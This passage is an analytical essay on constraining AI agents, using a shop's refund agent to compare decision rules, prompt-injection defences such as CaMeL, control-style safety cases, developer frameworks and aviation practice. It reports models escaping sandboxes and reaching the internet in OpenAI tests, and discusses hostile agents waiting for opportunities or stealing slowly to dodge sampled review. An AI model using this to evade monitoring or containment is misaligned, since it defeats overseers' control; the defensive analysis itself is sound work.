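Someone who accepts all this can still reply that limits are easier to test than behaviour. The shop might have to wait through millions of requests to see a rare failure, but it can tell an agent to break the refund cap and watch what happens. Improvements to a limit also last longer. If the developer replaces the model, the shop's 3,000 old test results are out of date, while a gap it has closed in its own software stays closed. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes that narrowing a written policy never permits something it used to forbid, as long as the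 enforcement works correctly. Nobody can promise that retraining a model won't introduce behaviour that the old version avoided.

OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October, describes a large-scale test in which the company used its strongest models to attack its own containment. The models escaped from hardened virtual machines, found new paths to the internet, and communicated between tasks that OpenAI had meant to isolate. It was better for OpenAI to learn this from its own test than from another incident like the one at Hugging Face, but the results show how many gaps can remain in limits that specialists have built.

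OpenAI described its current safeguards in November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 summarises them in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Frontier models now train offline behind several barriers. A sandbox restricts each model's permissions, virtual machines separate its work from the underlying computers, and a network boundary cuts the cluster off from the internet. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models keep trying to get out. The monitoring system calls security staff and automatically stops the job if it detects that a model has reached the internet.

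A central system can also stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, whether or not the researchers' own code includes a way to stop. If that system goes down, the output stops too. In 35 seconds, the shop's uncapped agent would issue another $1,400 in refunds. The 18 minutes it took on September 20 to send an alert and get a person's response would have cost about thirty times as much, so faster detection would now save more than a faster stop.

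The barriers' combined protection is hard to estimate because they may not fail independently. The same agent attacks each one, and an agent skilled enough to get through the first is probably more likely than average to get through the next. One misconfigured service might also open a way past two barriers at once. After the September escape, OpenAI added blocks in two layers that work independently, which should help with shared faults but not with an unusually capable attacker.

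OpenAI tests its sandboxes by attacking them with models it already has, but the model that most needs containing is the one in training, which may be better at escaping than any of them. If a team of models attacks a sandbox for a week and finds nothing, that shows only that the sandbox withstood those models for that long. There is no equivalent of the rule of three for turning this result into a bound on what a stronger model could do.

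Offline containment is also possible only while the model doesn't need to be online. 日本時事新聞 explains that when OpenAI's staff start using a new model for their real work, it can reach the internet, the company's Slack and its source code. OpenAI first tests the model's alignment, partly by replaying records of past coding work to see how the model tends to behave. It then relies more on that alignment, classifiers and monitoring than on isolation. OpenAI says that it can't yet depend on alignment alone to prevent harm in research, and it doesn't for internal use either, but a model that tests well for internal use gets access that it didn't have before.

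## Weighing the lost usefulness against the worst case

OpenAI could keep every new model offline for good, but then its staff couldn't use the models in their work. Most limits make a model less useful, and premise 5 is that this loss is worth accepting. To test that premise, we need to know how much usefulness a limit removes, how much harm it prevents, and how to compare the two when nobody knows how likely the harm is.

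### The refund agent's break-even point

Suppose removing the refund caps would be worth $200 a day to the shop, which is a generous figure. If each of the 875 customers who had to wait on the afternoon of the faulty kettles cost the shop $21 in staff time and lost business, there would have to be four such afternoons a year for the caps to cost $200 a day.

The usual way to decide is by expected loss, which is the size of each possible loss multiplied by its probability, all added together. If p is again the daily chance that the agent pays out everything it can, removing the caps pays only if

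p × ($2,000,000 − $5,000) < $200

which means that p has to be below about 1 in 10,000. By the rule of three, the owner would need about 30,000 days without such a failure to show this, or 82 years.

The owner could instead guess at p, for example by giving a 90% chance that it is 1 in 100,000 and a 10% chance that it is 1 in 1,000. The expected loss without caps is then $218 a day, so the caps should stay, even though the agent is probably very safe. Each day without a failure makes the worse figure less likely, and after 107 clean days the same calculation favours removing the caps. An owner who had started with 20% instead of 10% would have to wait about 925 days. Because the answer depends mostly on the original guess, this is an uncomfortable way to decide whether to risk $2 million.

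The owner could also set a cap between $5,000 a day and no limit. A cap of $40,000 would have covered all 1,000 kettle claims, so it would bring in most of the $200 a day and put only another $35,000 at risk. Raising the cap this far pays if p is below 1 in 175. Showing that would take 525 clean days, and the wait would cost $105,000 in lost usefulness, three times the extra money at risk. If the shop could survive losing $40,000, it should probably raise the cap without waiting. Removing the cap altogether would then add $1.96 million to the worst case and gain almost nothing.

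### Rules that don't need a probability

Several decision rules avoid guessing p by looking only at the possible outcomes. Suppose the capped agent saves the shop $100 a day compared with having staff pay every refund, so that an uncapped agent would save $300. To keep the outcomes simple, suppose also that the agent either works properly all year or fails on the first day, after which the owner stops using it. The shop's gain or loss over the year is then:

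| | No failure | Failure on the first day |
|---|---|---|
| Staff pay every refund | $0 | $0 |
| Agent with caps | +$36,500 | −$5,000 |
| Agent without caps | +$109,500 | −$2,000,000 |

Maximin picks the option whose worst outcome is the least bad. Here that means having staff pay every refund. Maximin would pick the staff even if the cap were $1 a day and the agent saved the shop a lot of money, because losing $1 is worse than losing nothing. It would probably rule out the staff too if the table included the risk that a clerk steals. The argument for assuming failure therefore can't rest on maximin, because maximin rules out even the capped agent that the argument is meant to allow.

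Minimax regret means choosing the option whose largest regret is smallest, where regret is how much worse an option turns out than the best one in the same circumstances. If the agent never fails, an owner who relies on staff misses out on $109,500, and one who uses the capped agent misses out on $73,000. If it fails, the capped agent costs $5,000 more than staff, and the uncapped agent costs $2 million more. The minimax choice is therefore the capped agent. This is a sensible answer, but it depends on the period. Over a single day, the largest regret is $300 for staff and $5,000 for the capped agent, so the minimax choice is staff.

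The Hurwicz rule, from the economist Leonid Hurwicz, scores each option by a weighted sum of its worst and best outcomes:

score = η × worst + (1 − η) × best

The weight η runs from 0, which ignores the worst case, to 1, which considers only the worst case (maximin). With the figures in the table, the capped agent beats the uncapped agent unless η is below about 0.035, and beats staff unless η is above about 0.88. Owners with very different attitudes to risk would therefore all keep the caps. But η measures the owner's caution, so testing the agent cannot determine what η ought to be.

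A tolerable-loss limit rules out every option that could lose more than a set amount, then lets the owner choose among the rest by expected loss and benefit. If the shop can bear to lose at most $5,000, the limit rules out the uncapped agent. The capped agent is then worth having if p is below 1 in 50, which 150 clean days would show. The argument for assuming failure depends on this rule, because the rule allows useful agents without requiring anyone to know the chance of a disaster.

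The limit does create a sharp boundary, since it allows a possible loss of $5,000 but not one of $5,001, however useful the extra dollar of risk might be. The owner also needs a basis for the amount, such as the cash the shop needs for next month's wages. The limit has to cover the combined losses from all the shop's agents, because copies of one model can fail on the same day.

### Delegating to an AI that may be hostile

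*Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2026) works out what the Hurwicz rule implies for someone who can't tell whether an AI is on their side. In its model, a designer decides who gets a treatment that helps some people and harms others. Treating someone it helps scores +1, treating someone it harms scores −1, and leaving someone untreated scores 0. The designer knows what share of each group would benefit, but not which people. An AI can see more about each person. It is either aligned and tries to maximize the total score, or misaligned and tries to minimize it.

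Fudenberg and Liang's main example can be applied to refunds. Suppose the shop gets 90 claims, of which 40 are genuine, and scores +1 for paying a genuine claim and −1 for paying a false one. If the owner ignores the agent, the best policy is to pay nobody, which scores 0 whatever the agent is like. They call this the distrust point. At the other extreme, the reliance point, the owner shows the agent everything and tells it to pay exactly 40 claims. An aligned agent pays the 40 genuine ones and scores +40, while a misaligned agent pays 40 false ones and scores −40.

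Smaller quotas fall on a straight line between the two. With a quota of 20, for example, the best case is +20 and the worst is −20. Each extra point of possible gain adds one point of possible loss, so an owner who gives the worst case more than half the weight should distrust the agent completely, and one who gives it less than half should rely on the agent fully.

The designer can set a quota, or treatment rate, which limits how much the AI decides, or restrict the AI's information. Only restricting information can improve the one-for-one trade between the best and worst cases. Suppose the agent's information can prove some claims genuine, but any set of claims it can pick out is at least one-third genuine. With a quota of 15, an aligned agent still scores +15. A misaligned agent has to pay at least 5 genuine claims and at most 10 false ones, so its worst score is −5. With η at 5/8, the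 restricted information and quota of 15 score +2.5 under the Hurwicz rule, while full information and a quota of 40 score −10.

When most claims are false, the best restriction lets the agent see evidence that a claim is genuine, such as a courier's report of a lost parcel. The owner may want to withhold evidence that a claim is false, such as a list of known fraudsters, because a misaligned agent could use it to decide whom to pay. When most claims are genuine, the advice is reversed. This would be hard to follow in practice because a capable model may be able to infer much of the hidden evidence from ordinary order records. Fudenberg and Liang assume that the designer can freely set the bounds on information, and they leave deriving those bounds from real data to later work.

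As the designer gives the worst case more weight, the AI gets less information and the designer stops relying on it in one group after another. This happens first in the groups with the most predictable outcomes, where the AI has least to add. In an example with three groups whose success rates are 1/10, 7/10 and 4/9, the model's formulas show reliance ending at η = 0.56, 0.71 and 0.9 respectively, where η is the weight on the worst case. When only the worst case counts, the designer gives the AI no useful information about anyone, and the whole line shrinks to the distrust point, as it did for the shop's capped agent under maximin.

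The shop's daily cap limits how much the agent can do, as a quota does. But it removes $1.995 million from the worst case for only $200 a day, because the agent would almost never have a good use for most of the money it can no longer spend. This is consistent with the result about quotas. In the model, a misaligned agent with no quota could pay all 50 false claims, and a quota of 40 prevents ten of those payments without stopping an aligned agent from paying anyone who deserves it. The one-for-one trade begins only when the limit starts to block refunds that the shop would want to make.

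Fudenberg and Liang assume that the AI is either entirely helpful or entirely hostile, and that the designer decides only once. This reasonably describes an agent that may have been hijacked, but it is too pessimistic about a careless one, which would have to be very unlucky to pick 40 false claims out of 90. An owner who can check some of the payments would also learn something about which kind of agent it is, but Fudenberg and Liang leave that for future work.

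### Trusting an agent with everything or with a few things

People often delegate to someone whose aims differ from theirs, such as a financial adviser who charges more than they would like. Herrmann, Chari and colleagues examine when it makes sense to delegate to an AI in this way in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2026). Unlike Fudenberg and Liang, they use probabilities throughout. Their answer depends on how accurate the agent's beliefs are, how closely its values match those of the person delegating, and which decisions and actions are open to it (its reach).

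They first consider someone who would hand the agent any decision. If the agent shares that person's values, this requires what they call total trust, meaning that whenever the person learns that the agent expects some quantity to be at least a certain amount, the person must come to expect at least that amount too. If the agent's values may differ, the condition is even harder to meet. Once the person knows exactly what the agent believes and wants, the agent must prefer one action to another whenever the person does. The condition is demanding because it covers every possible decision, so even a small disagreement will determine the choice in some of them.

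Delegating a limited range of decisions to an agent requires much less than adopting its beliefs in general. In one example, someone who thinks there is a 50% chance of rain will be offered a bet that pays $1 if it rains, at a price they don't yet know. They can let an agent decide whether to take it. The agent is badly underconfident, putting the chance of rain at 60% when rain is certain and at 40% when rain is impossible. The person would disagree with both figures. But the agent never does worse than the person would alone, and it does better when the price is between 40 and 60 cents. The person can therefore let the agent decide about this bet, even though they would be foolish to adopt its beliefs in general.

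An agent with access to more options can also be worth delegating to despite some misalignment. In one example, Alice can open any of three boxes, some of which contain losses, and Bob can open those and two better ones. They have the same beliefs and approach to risk. Alice makes an average of $0.67 on each box she comes across and Bob makes $1.90. If Bob kept $1 each time, Alice would still do better by delegating to him, because she would get $0.90. But access to more options can count against an agent, since the extra boxes might have held ruinous losses.

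The scoring method that Herrmann and colleagues use to compare such cases can recommend delegating even when it lowers the average payoff. In another of their examples, Alice pays Bob $50 to decide whether to open a box. The method recommends delegating, but Alice would lose about $27 on average, compared with nothing if she left the box shut. The error arises because the method credits Bob for turning down outcomes that look worse only because of his fee. Comparing average payoffs directly avoids this mistake and still supports delegating in the examples with the bet and the five boxes.

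The shop's caps and missing tools limit the range of decisions its agent can make. An agent that can't sign contracts or send payouts doesn't need good judgement about either, so the owner needs to trust it only about refunds. An agent with full access to someone's browser is much closer to the case where the person hands over everything. Reducing how much an owner has to trust an agent's judgement is a reason to limit it that doesn't depend on assuming the worst, so it applies even to someone who decides entirely by expected loss.

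### What strict designs cost in practice

The shop's daily cap doesn't make its agent less useful on most days. Other restrictions reduce an agent's usefulness much more, especially those that control what it may do with text from strangers. The best known of these is CaMeL, a 2025 design that *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes. One model writes a plan from the user's request alone. A second model reads the emails, web pages and other untrusted material, but has no tools. Ordinary software carries out the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks it against security policies before every tool call. Planted text can therefore change a value in the plan, but can't add a step to it.

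*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, with comparable performance on the tasks themselves. Later measurements are less favourable. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) ran CaMeL with GPT-5.2 on the banking tasks. It completed 32 of 48 attempts with its security policies off and 18 with them on. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. SecureClaw, a less rigid design, completed 59 but didn't stop every attack.

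Better models lose less usefulness under CaMeL. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL without security policies on tasks about industrial equipment. It lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. On a version of AgentDojo with several cooperating agents, it cut the share of successful attacks from 12.9% to 0.2%, but GPT-5.5 had already resisted all 949 attacks without it. For that model, the test showed a loss of usefulness and no gain in security, though an attacker who adapted to the model would probably succeed more often than one using a fixed set of attacks.

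Most of the lost tasks fail because CaMeL writes its plan before seeing the data. If an order record shows that the customer must return the kettle first, the plan may have no step for that. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentDyn* that AgentDojo understates this problem, because only 6 of its 97 tasks need a change of plan. They wrote 60 tasks that all need one, such as buying something from a site that turns out to require a login. CaMeL completed none of these, according to *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (2026).

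Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking have an even harder time planning ahead. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL for them by having the planner write about 40 branches for each task to cover what might appear on the screen. Of 109 tasks that an unrestricted agent using Claude had completed, the restricted version completed 57% with five attempts at each, but only 28% on the first attempt.

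Newer designs lose less usefulness. *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* presents GAAP, a design whose structure caused about 4% of all tasks to fail. On Li and colleagues' tasks, it did 10% worse than an unprotected agent, assuming that the user approved every disclosure of private data. *APPA* (2026) describes a design that lets an agent recover from a block and continue its task. In the harder of two test settings, it completed 69.2% to 76.7% of tasks without a successful attack, depending on the model, compared with 35.8% to 45.0% for an earlier design. In the easier setting, it did slightly worse than the earlier design with one of the three models.

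Garby and colleagues' own agent, Randori, completed 36 of 48 banking attempts with GPT-5.2 while its protections were on, and across three models it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. Part of its advantage comes from an exception. Before seeing any data, the planning model may mark certain untrusted data as acceptable for a sensitive action, such as a payment. Without this, the agent could not complete some tasks, such as making whatever payment a file specifies. Both successful attacks changed the contents of such a file. The exception is probably worth having, but some of the recovered usefulness therefore came from relaxing the restriction.

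Whether a strict design is worth the tasks it loses depends on how much damage an attack could do. In *SPA* (2026), tracking where data came from stopped the only four attacks that had succeeded in 949 attempts, but lowered the share of tasks completed from 53% to 29%. By a rough calculation from these results, the shop would lose about 57 tasks for each successful attack it prevented if every task came with an attack, and about 5,700 if only 1 task in 100 did. At $2 of staff time per lost task, the second figure comes to $11,400 for each attack prevented. That is worth paying if one attack could take $2 million, but not if the daily cap already limits the loss to $5,000. Even with the cap, the shop might still want the strict design to protect customers' records.

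### When the worst case should decide

Averages make an arrangement that could close the shop look safer than it is. At the break-even point, where p is exactly 1 in 10,000, the uncapped agent has a 31% chance of emptying the account within ten years.

One way to take this into account is to value money by its logarithm, so that losing half of what you have is equally bad whether you are rich or poor. If the shop is worth $2.2 million, removing the caps then makes sense only if p is below about 1 in 26,000, instead of 1 in 10,000. If a failure would leave the shop with nothing, no value of p above zero is low enough. That rule is too strict to follow exactly, since every shop accepts a tiny chance of ruin from things like fires and lawsuits. But it shows why an owner could reasonably keep the caps even after seeing persuasive evidence that the agent was safe enough on average.

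Irreversible harm also deserves extra weight. The owner can raise a cap later but can't undo a leak of customers' addresses. Starting with the tighter limit keeps both choices open, which justifies some lost usefulness as long as the owner expects to learn something in the meantime. A leak also harms customers, who had no say in how much risk the shop took, so the decision shouldn't depend only on how much risk the owner will accept.

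The case for setting permissions by the worst outcome is strongest when the harm would be ruinous or irreversible and nobody can find out how likely it is. Not knowing the probability isn't enough by itself. If an agent can only hand out $5 vouchers, its owner can afford to find out by letting it try and counting its mistakes.

Looking at the worst case also doesn't help when doing without the agent could be just as bad. Suppose a hospital is considering an agent that checks prescriptions for dangerous drug combinations overnight, when no pharmacist is on duty. With or without the agent, the worst outcome is that a dangerous combination goes unnoticed and a patient dies. Maximin treats the two options as equal, and a tolerable-loss limit would rule out both. To choose between them, the hospital has to estimate how many dangerous prescriptions the agent would catch and how often its false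 alarms would delay needed treatment.

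## Safety cases that do not rely on the model being trustworthy

Even if the hospital had good estimates of how its prescription agent would perform, it would still have to persuade its board, or a regulator, that those estimates justified using it. Several industries, including car manufacturing and healthcare, use safety cases for this purpose, as do people responsible for the safety of high-rise buildings. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on applying the method to AI, quotes a standard definition of a safety case that begins "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence". The argument has to show that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment.

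### Claims, evidence and assumptions

The shop's owner could turn the test of 3,000 old refund requests into a small safety case. The claim is that the agent fails harmfully no more than about once a day. The evidence is that the test found no harmful failures, and the argument connecting this to the claim is the rule of three. The assumptions are that future requests will resemble the old ones, that someone would have noticed any failure, and that the agent will stay the same. An employee who knows that the order database goes down every few weeks can then reject the first assumption without disputing the test.

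In *Safety Cases* (2024), Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues adapted the method to AI systems that might cause a catastrophe, such as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Their version has to show that the chance of a catastrophe during a stated period, the deployment window, is below a threshold such as 0.1%. The length of the window matters as much as the threshold, because a 0.1% chance each year adds up to about 1% over ten years, while a 0.1% chance each month adds up to about 11%.

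The developer first describes the whole system, including the people and ordinary software around the models, and lists the unacceptable outcomes. It then gives reasons to believe its assumptions about the setting, such as that outsiders can't steal the model. Next, it divides the system into parts and argues that no part is likely to cause any of these outcomes by itself. Finally, it does the same for parts acting together. Without this last step, an energy company could wrongly conclude that a million water-heater agents are safe together because each is safe by itself.

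### Four kinds of argument

Clymer and colleagues describe four kinds of argument a developer could use: inability, control, trustworthiness and deference. They expect developers to move through these arguments in that order as models become more powerful.

An inability argument claims that a model couldn't cause the harm in any realistic setting, even unsupervised and with plenty of computing power. Testers work out what the model would have to do to cause the harm, then design tasks that any model capable of causing it should be able to complete. If the model fails these tasks even after training on them, it is probably too weak to cause the harm. The shop can't use this argument, because any model that can fill in an order number can issue a wrong refund.

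A control argument is that the model can't cause the harm with the existing safeguards in place, even though it might if nothing restricted it.

A trustworthiness argument claims that the model could cause the harm but won't, because it reliably behaves as intended. An owner who removes the refund caps after a good run of tests is relying on this kind of argument. Rare failures and changing conditions are problems for it, and Clymer and colleagues add that a model's users may together put much more effort into manipulating it than its testers did. The developer also has to rule out a model that behaves well while it waits for an opportunity to do harm, which is harder if the model can recognise a test. Clymer and colleagues thought that ruling this out would probably require fundamental research advances.

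Deference means accepting an AI adviser's judgement that another system is safe. Somebody first has to show that the adviser is trustworthy and judges at least as reliably as human experts.

### Assuming that the model is hostile

A safety case built on control arguments should hold even if the model is trying to cause harm. Clymer and colleagues have the developer assume that some models and users will pursue their "best available strategy" for causing a catastrophe. A red team plays the attacker, trying to find those strategies and carry them out against the safeguards. The case succeeds if the red team fails and the developer can show that the model wouldn't have done better.

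*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025), which applies safety cases to models that might manipulate people, notes that inability and control arguments both work only while a model's abilities are below some threshold. Once a model is about as good as human experts, the developer can't easily claim that a red team has found the worst it could do. A control-style case therefore still depends on the model's abilities being limited, even though it assumes the worst about the model's intentions.

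A control-style safety case spares the developer from estimating how often the model will turn against its operator. For the shop, this was part of the probability p that no affordable test could measure precisely. The developer in effect sets p to 1 and estimates how often an attempt would succeed, which testers can measure by attacking the safeguards themselves.

### Comparison with blast-radius analysis

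Blast-radius analysis works from an agent's permissions, so it covers a mistake, a hijacked agent and a hostile model. In all three cases, for example, an agent with access to a payment account can't pay out more than the account holds. But the three aren't equally likely to reach the worst case. A mistaken agent would do the most damaging thing available only by bad luck, and it doesn't hide what it is doing. A hijacked agent may do the most damaging thing if the attacker wants it to. A hostile model could behave perfectly for months and wait for a good opportunity to cause harm. An operator who expects only mistakes can count on noticing most of them, while a control-style safety case has to allow for a model that tries to avoid detection.

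A control-style safety case needs the balance, caps and response times used to calculate a blast radius, along with measurements of what the model can do and how well the safeguards withstand a determined attempt to bypass them. These measurements matter less when the limit is simpler, because even a highly capable model cannot withdraw $6,000 from an account that holds $5,000.

Blast-radius analysis is based on how much damage the operator could bear, regardless of probability. A control-style case can allow for much worse damage if it is unlikely enough, and Clymer and colleagues recommend lower probability thresholds for worse outcomes. Suppose the shop could show that an uncapped agent, even one determined to empty the $2 million account, had only a 0.1% chance of doing so within a year. The expected loss would be at most $2,000 a year, and removing the caps was worth $73,000 a year.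 A control-style case could justify removing them. Under the five-premise argument for assuming failure, the shop would still keep the caps, because it can't bear to lose $2 million.

So a control-style case can justify giving an agent more authority than the argument for assuming failure allows. It relies on measurements of the safeguards and the model's abilities, not on the model's good behaviour. These measurements could require a lot of testing. Even if the agent had only one chance a year to empty the account, supporting the 0.1% figure under the rule of three would take about 3,000 test attempts, all unsuccessful and each as good as anything the agent might try.

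### A safety case for the refund agent

The shop's own control-style case could be quite short:

1. **Claim:** For the next three months, the agent can't pay out more than $5,000 between one daily check and the next, or show customers anyone else's orders.
2. **Assumed failure:** The agent wants to take as much as it can, knows the shop's rules and tries to avoid notice.
3. **Argument:** Refunds come from an account holding $5,000, which the owner tops up by hand after each check. The order tool returns only the logged-in customer's orders, and the agent can't reach any other account or record.
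4. **Evidence:** A programmer has read the code for both tools and searched for stray credentials. A tester with a stronger model than the agent's spent a week trying to break the limits and failed.
5. **Other assumptions:** The payment company enforces the key's permissions, and the owner really does check every day.
6. **Expiry:** The case lapses after three months, or sooner if anyone changes the model, the tools or the payment software.

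This claim doesn't cover slow theft, which a hostile agent would probably prefer. Suppose a reviewer checks 20 randomly chosen refunds each week and always recognises a false one. If the agent steals $500 a day, 1 refund in 5 is false, and the chance that all 20 are genuine is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. The reviewer would almost certainly find the theft at the first weekly check, after the agent had taken $3,500.

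The agent wouldn't gain by stealing more slowly. If it steals a small amount, x dollars a day, on top of $2,000 in genuine refunds, the chance of catching it in any week is about 20 × x/2,000, or x/100. Catching it therefore takes about 100/x weeks on average. The agent takes 7x dollars a week, so the average total is

7x × 100/x = $700

however small x is. The owner can work this out without knowing whether the agent is hostile, but does need to know how good the reviewer is. If the reviewer misses half of the false refunds, the average total doubles to $1,400. The owner could measure this by adding some known false claims to the sample.

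### How AI developers use safety cases

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, ties safeguards to a model's measured ability. OpenAI doesn't deploy a model that reaches the "High" level until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and at the "Critical" level it also requires safeguards during development. An internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

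In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further, calling for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its attempts. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". It acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be difficult, because each advance in capability brings new complexity.

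According to 卜's Chinese news report, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the documentation covers the model's alignment training, containment and monitoring. A colleague then looks for flaws in the argument, assesses the risk independently and writes a dissenting report, and the training team has to respond. The senior reviewers include the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run. If someone finds a new problem that could invalidate the case, such as a security vulnerability, the guidelines call for a plan to pause all affected runs.

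OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, divides a model's life into research, internal use and release. 日本時事新聞 reports that a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review each time before the model moves to the next stage. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the release. In Clymer and colleagues' terms, OpenAI relies mostly on a control argument during research, then more on trustworthiness as staff and eventually the public start using the model. Clymer and colleagues expected developers to make this shift as models became more powerful, but at OpenAI a single model goes through it on the way to release.

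Anthropic publishes risk reports, which resemble safety cases but estimate how much risk there is. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* as practice, covering the models the company had deployed as of summer 2025. They judged that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of a model's own misaligned actions contributing substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic published the report with one review by its own staff and another by METR.

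Anthropic issued its first regular risk report in February 2026, assessing a few catastrophic risks based on the models' abilities and the safeguards around them. The next report, in August, covered misaligned models in high-stakes settings, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. Its conclusions were less favourable than February's, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

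### Objections and replies

A safety case covers only the harms its writers thought of. *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) explains that safety engineers draw a boundary around the system they are responsible for, specify the conditions it will work in, and usually concentrate on its intended use rather than deliberate attacks. Long argues that it isn't clear how to apply these methods to advanced AI. Drawing the boundary can be difficult even for a simple agent. PocketOS, for example, could easily have left Railway's handling of deletions outside the boundary of its own system.

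A boundary can also leave out a whole stage of a model's life. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applied its risk assessments to released models and, in some cases, to internal use where a model might get around oversight. The models that broke into Hugging Face two months later were still in training or evaluation at OpenAI. The September guidelines address training directly.

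One reply is that the people writing a safety case can list bad outcomes, such as losing the live database, without foreseeing every route to them. Clymer and colleagues also recommend that reviewers read a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous, alongside the safety case. OpenAI's dissenting report serves a similar purpose. A sceptical colleague will catch some omissions this way, probably more for an agent with two tools than for one with a browser.

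Another objection is that the evidence goes out of date with each new model. Clymer and colleagues would approve a system only for a limited period, have auditors keep checking the safety case, and revoke approval if the case no longer held. Evidence about simple limits, such as the $5,000 refund account, also remains valid when the model changes.

A safety case's assumptions can turn out to be false even when the model stays the same. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's bioweapon filters were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months, which the company disclosed in its August report. Any safety case that assumed the filters were on would have been wrong about all of those exchanges.

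Repeating the tests may not be enough for very capable models. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* predicts that inability and control arguments will eventually fail, leaving developers to rely on trustworthiness. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that nobody currently knows how to make a compelling case, even in theory, that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Westover is discussing whether safety cases should decide when frontier developers have to halt. The objection has less force against the shop, whose case only has to show that the model can't do much harm with two tools and $5,000.

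Developers also mostly judge their own safety cases. Westover expects commercial pressure and the lack of settled standards to turn safety cases into a stamp of approval for carrying on dangerously. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, GovAI welcomes the risk reports for their transparency but says they "still largely rely on self-reporting". A developer might not report at all. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, covers a complaint by the watchdog Midas Project that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to, including for loss of control.

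In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi describes starting out sceptical of Anthropic's self-reporting and being won over because the company revealed alarming things it didn't have to. This view assumes that Anthropic isn't leaving out the worst, which readers can't check from a report the company wrote itself.

Both companies have brought in outsiders to check some of this. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the company's directors, has been able to request external reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as outside assessors of its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The arrangement includes rules on disputes, conflicts of interest and publication.

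The shop's owner is also judging their own case, but has a good reason to be honest about the refund limit because the shop loses money if the limit fails. That incentive is weaker for a leak of customers' addresses, and weaker still for a catastrophe that would mostly hurt people outside the company responsible. An insurer who doubted the shop's case could make coverage conditional on hiring someone to attack the limits for a day. Outsiders who doubt OpenAI's or Anthropic's case can't test the safeguards on its unreleased models unless the company gives them access.

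## How aviation and nuclear engineering set the limits of automatic systems

An airline can't carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until a regulator has accepted the manufacturer's evidence that it is safe. The owner of a nuclear plant needs similar approval before starting it up. Regulators in both fields at first assumed that parts would fail and required designs that could cope with those failures. They later added estimates of how often failures happen but kept the original assumption.

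### One failure must never be enough

In the United States, the main rule for the systems on large passenger aircraft is section 25.1309 of the federal aviation regulations. The Federal Aviation Administration enforces it, and its *System Design and Analysis* (2024) describes one accepted way to comply. Manufacturers classify each possible failure by how much harm it could do. A catastrophic failure would kill at least two people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. Such failures must be extremely improbable, which in calculations means a probability of about one in a billion or less per flight hour, and no single failure may cause a catastrophic one.

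Under the ban on single failures, designers must assume that any one part will fail during any flight, "regardless of its probability", and the aircraft has to survive. Even a valve that has never failed therefore can't be the only safeguard against a crash. The FAA wrote in an earlier edition, *System Design and Analysis* (1988), that service experience without such a failure may be extensive, but "it can never be enough". The main exception is for failures that any knowledgeable, experienced person would agree won't happen, and a manufacturer can't use probabilities to argue for this exception.

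The FAA also treats several failures as one unless the manufacturer can show they are independent. Two pumps count as one if losing a shared power supply would stop both. By the same standard, a second copy of the shop's model wouldn't count as a separate safeguard against wrong refunds.

Measured reliability matters when a catastrophe requires two failures. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a backup has already failed unnoticed, and the main part fails once in a million flight hours. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing both is about one in a billion per hour. Nobody could confirm the combined figure by testing the whole system, but engineers can learn the figures for the backup and the main part from parts in service.

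The one-in-a-billion target came from accident records and a rough guess. In the 1960s, British regulators working on Concorde estimated that aircraft had about one severe accident per million flight hours, and that the aircraft's own systems caused about 10% of them. They therefore allowed all the systems together one accident per 10 million hours. They assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the allowance equally among them, which gave each a limit of one in a billion flight hours. The FAA warns that a calculation that meets the target isn't enough if experience suggests that the failure can happen.

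For less serious failures, a good record can be enough. A major failure significantly reduces safety margins or significantly increases the crew's workload. If a system closely resembles one on other aircraft, the FAA will usually accept a design review and a satisfactory service history as evidence that major failures are rare enough. This is close to the ceiling version of the argument for assuming failure, because a good record counts only where people could tolerate the result of a single failure.

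### Software without a failure rate

This arithmetic doesn't work for software. Pumps wear out, and a manufacturer can record how long they last. A programming mistake is present in every copy from the start and causes a failure whenever the circumstances that trigger it occur. In 1988 the FAA said it wasn't feasible to assess the number or kinds of errors left after testing, and referred manufacturers to a separate standard, whose current version is DO-178C.

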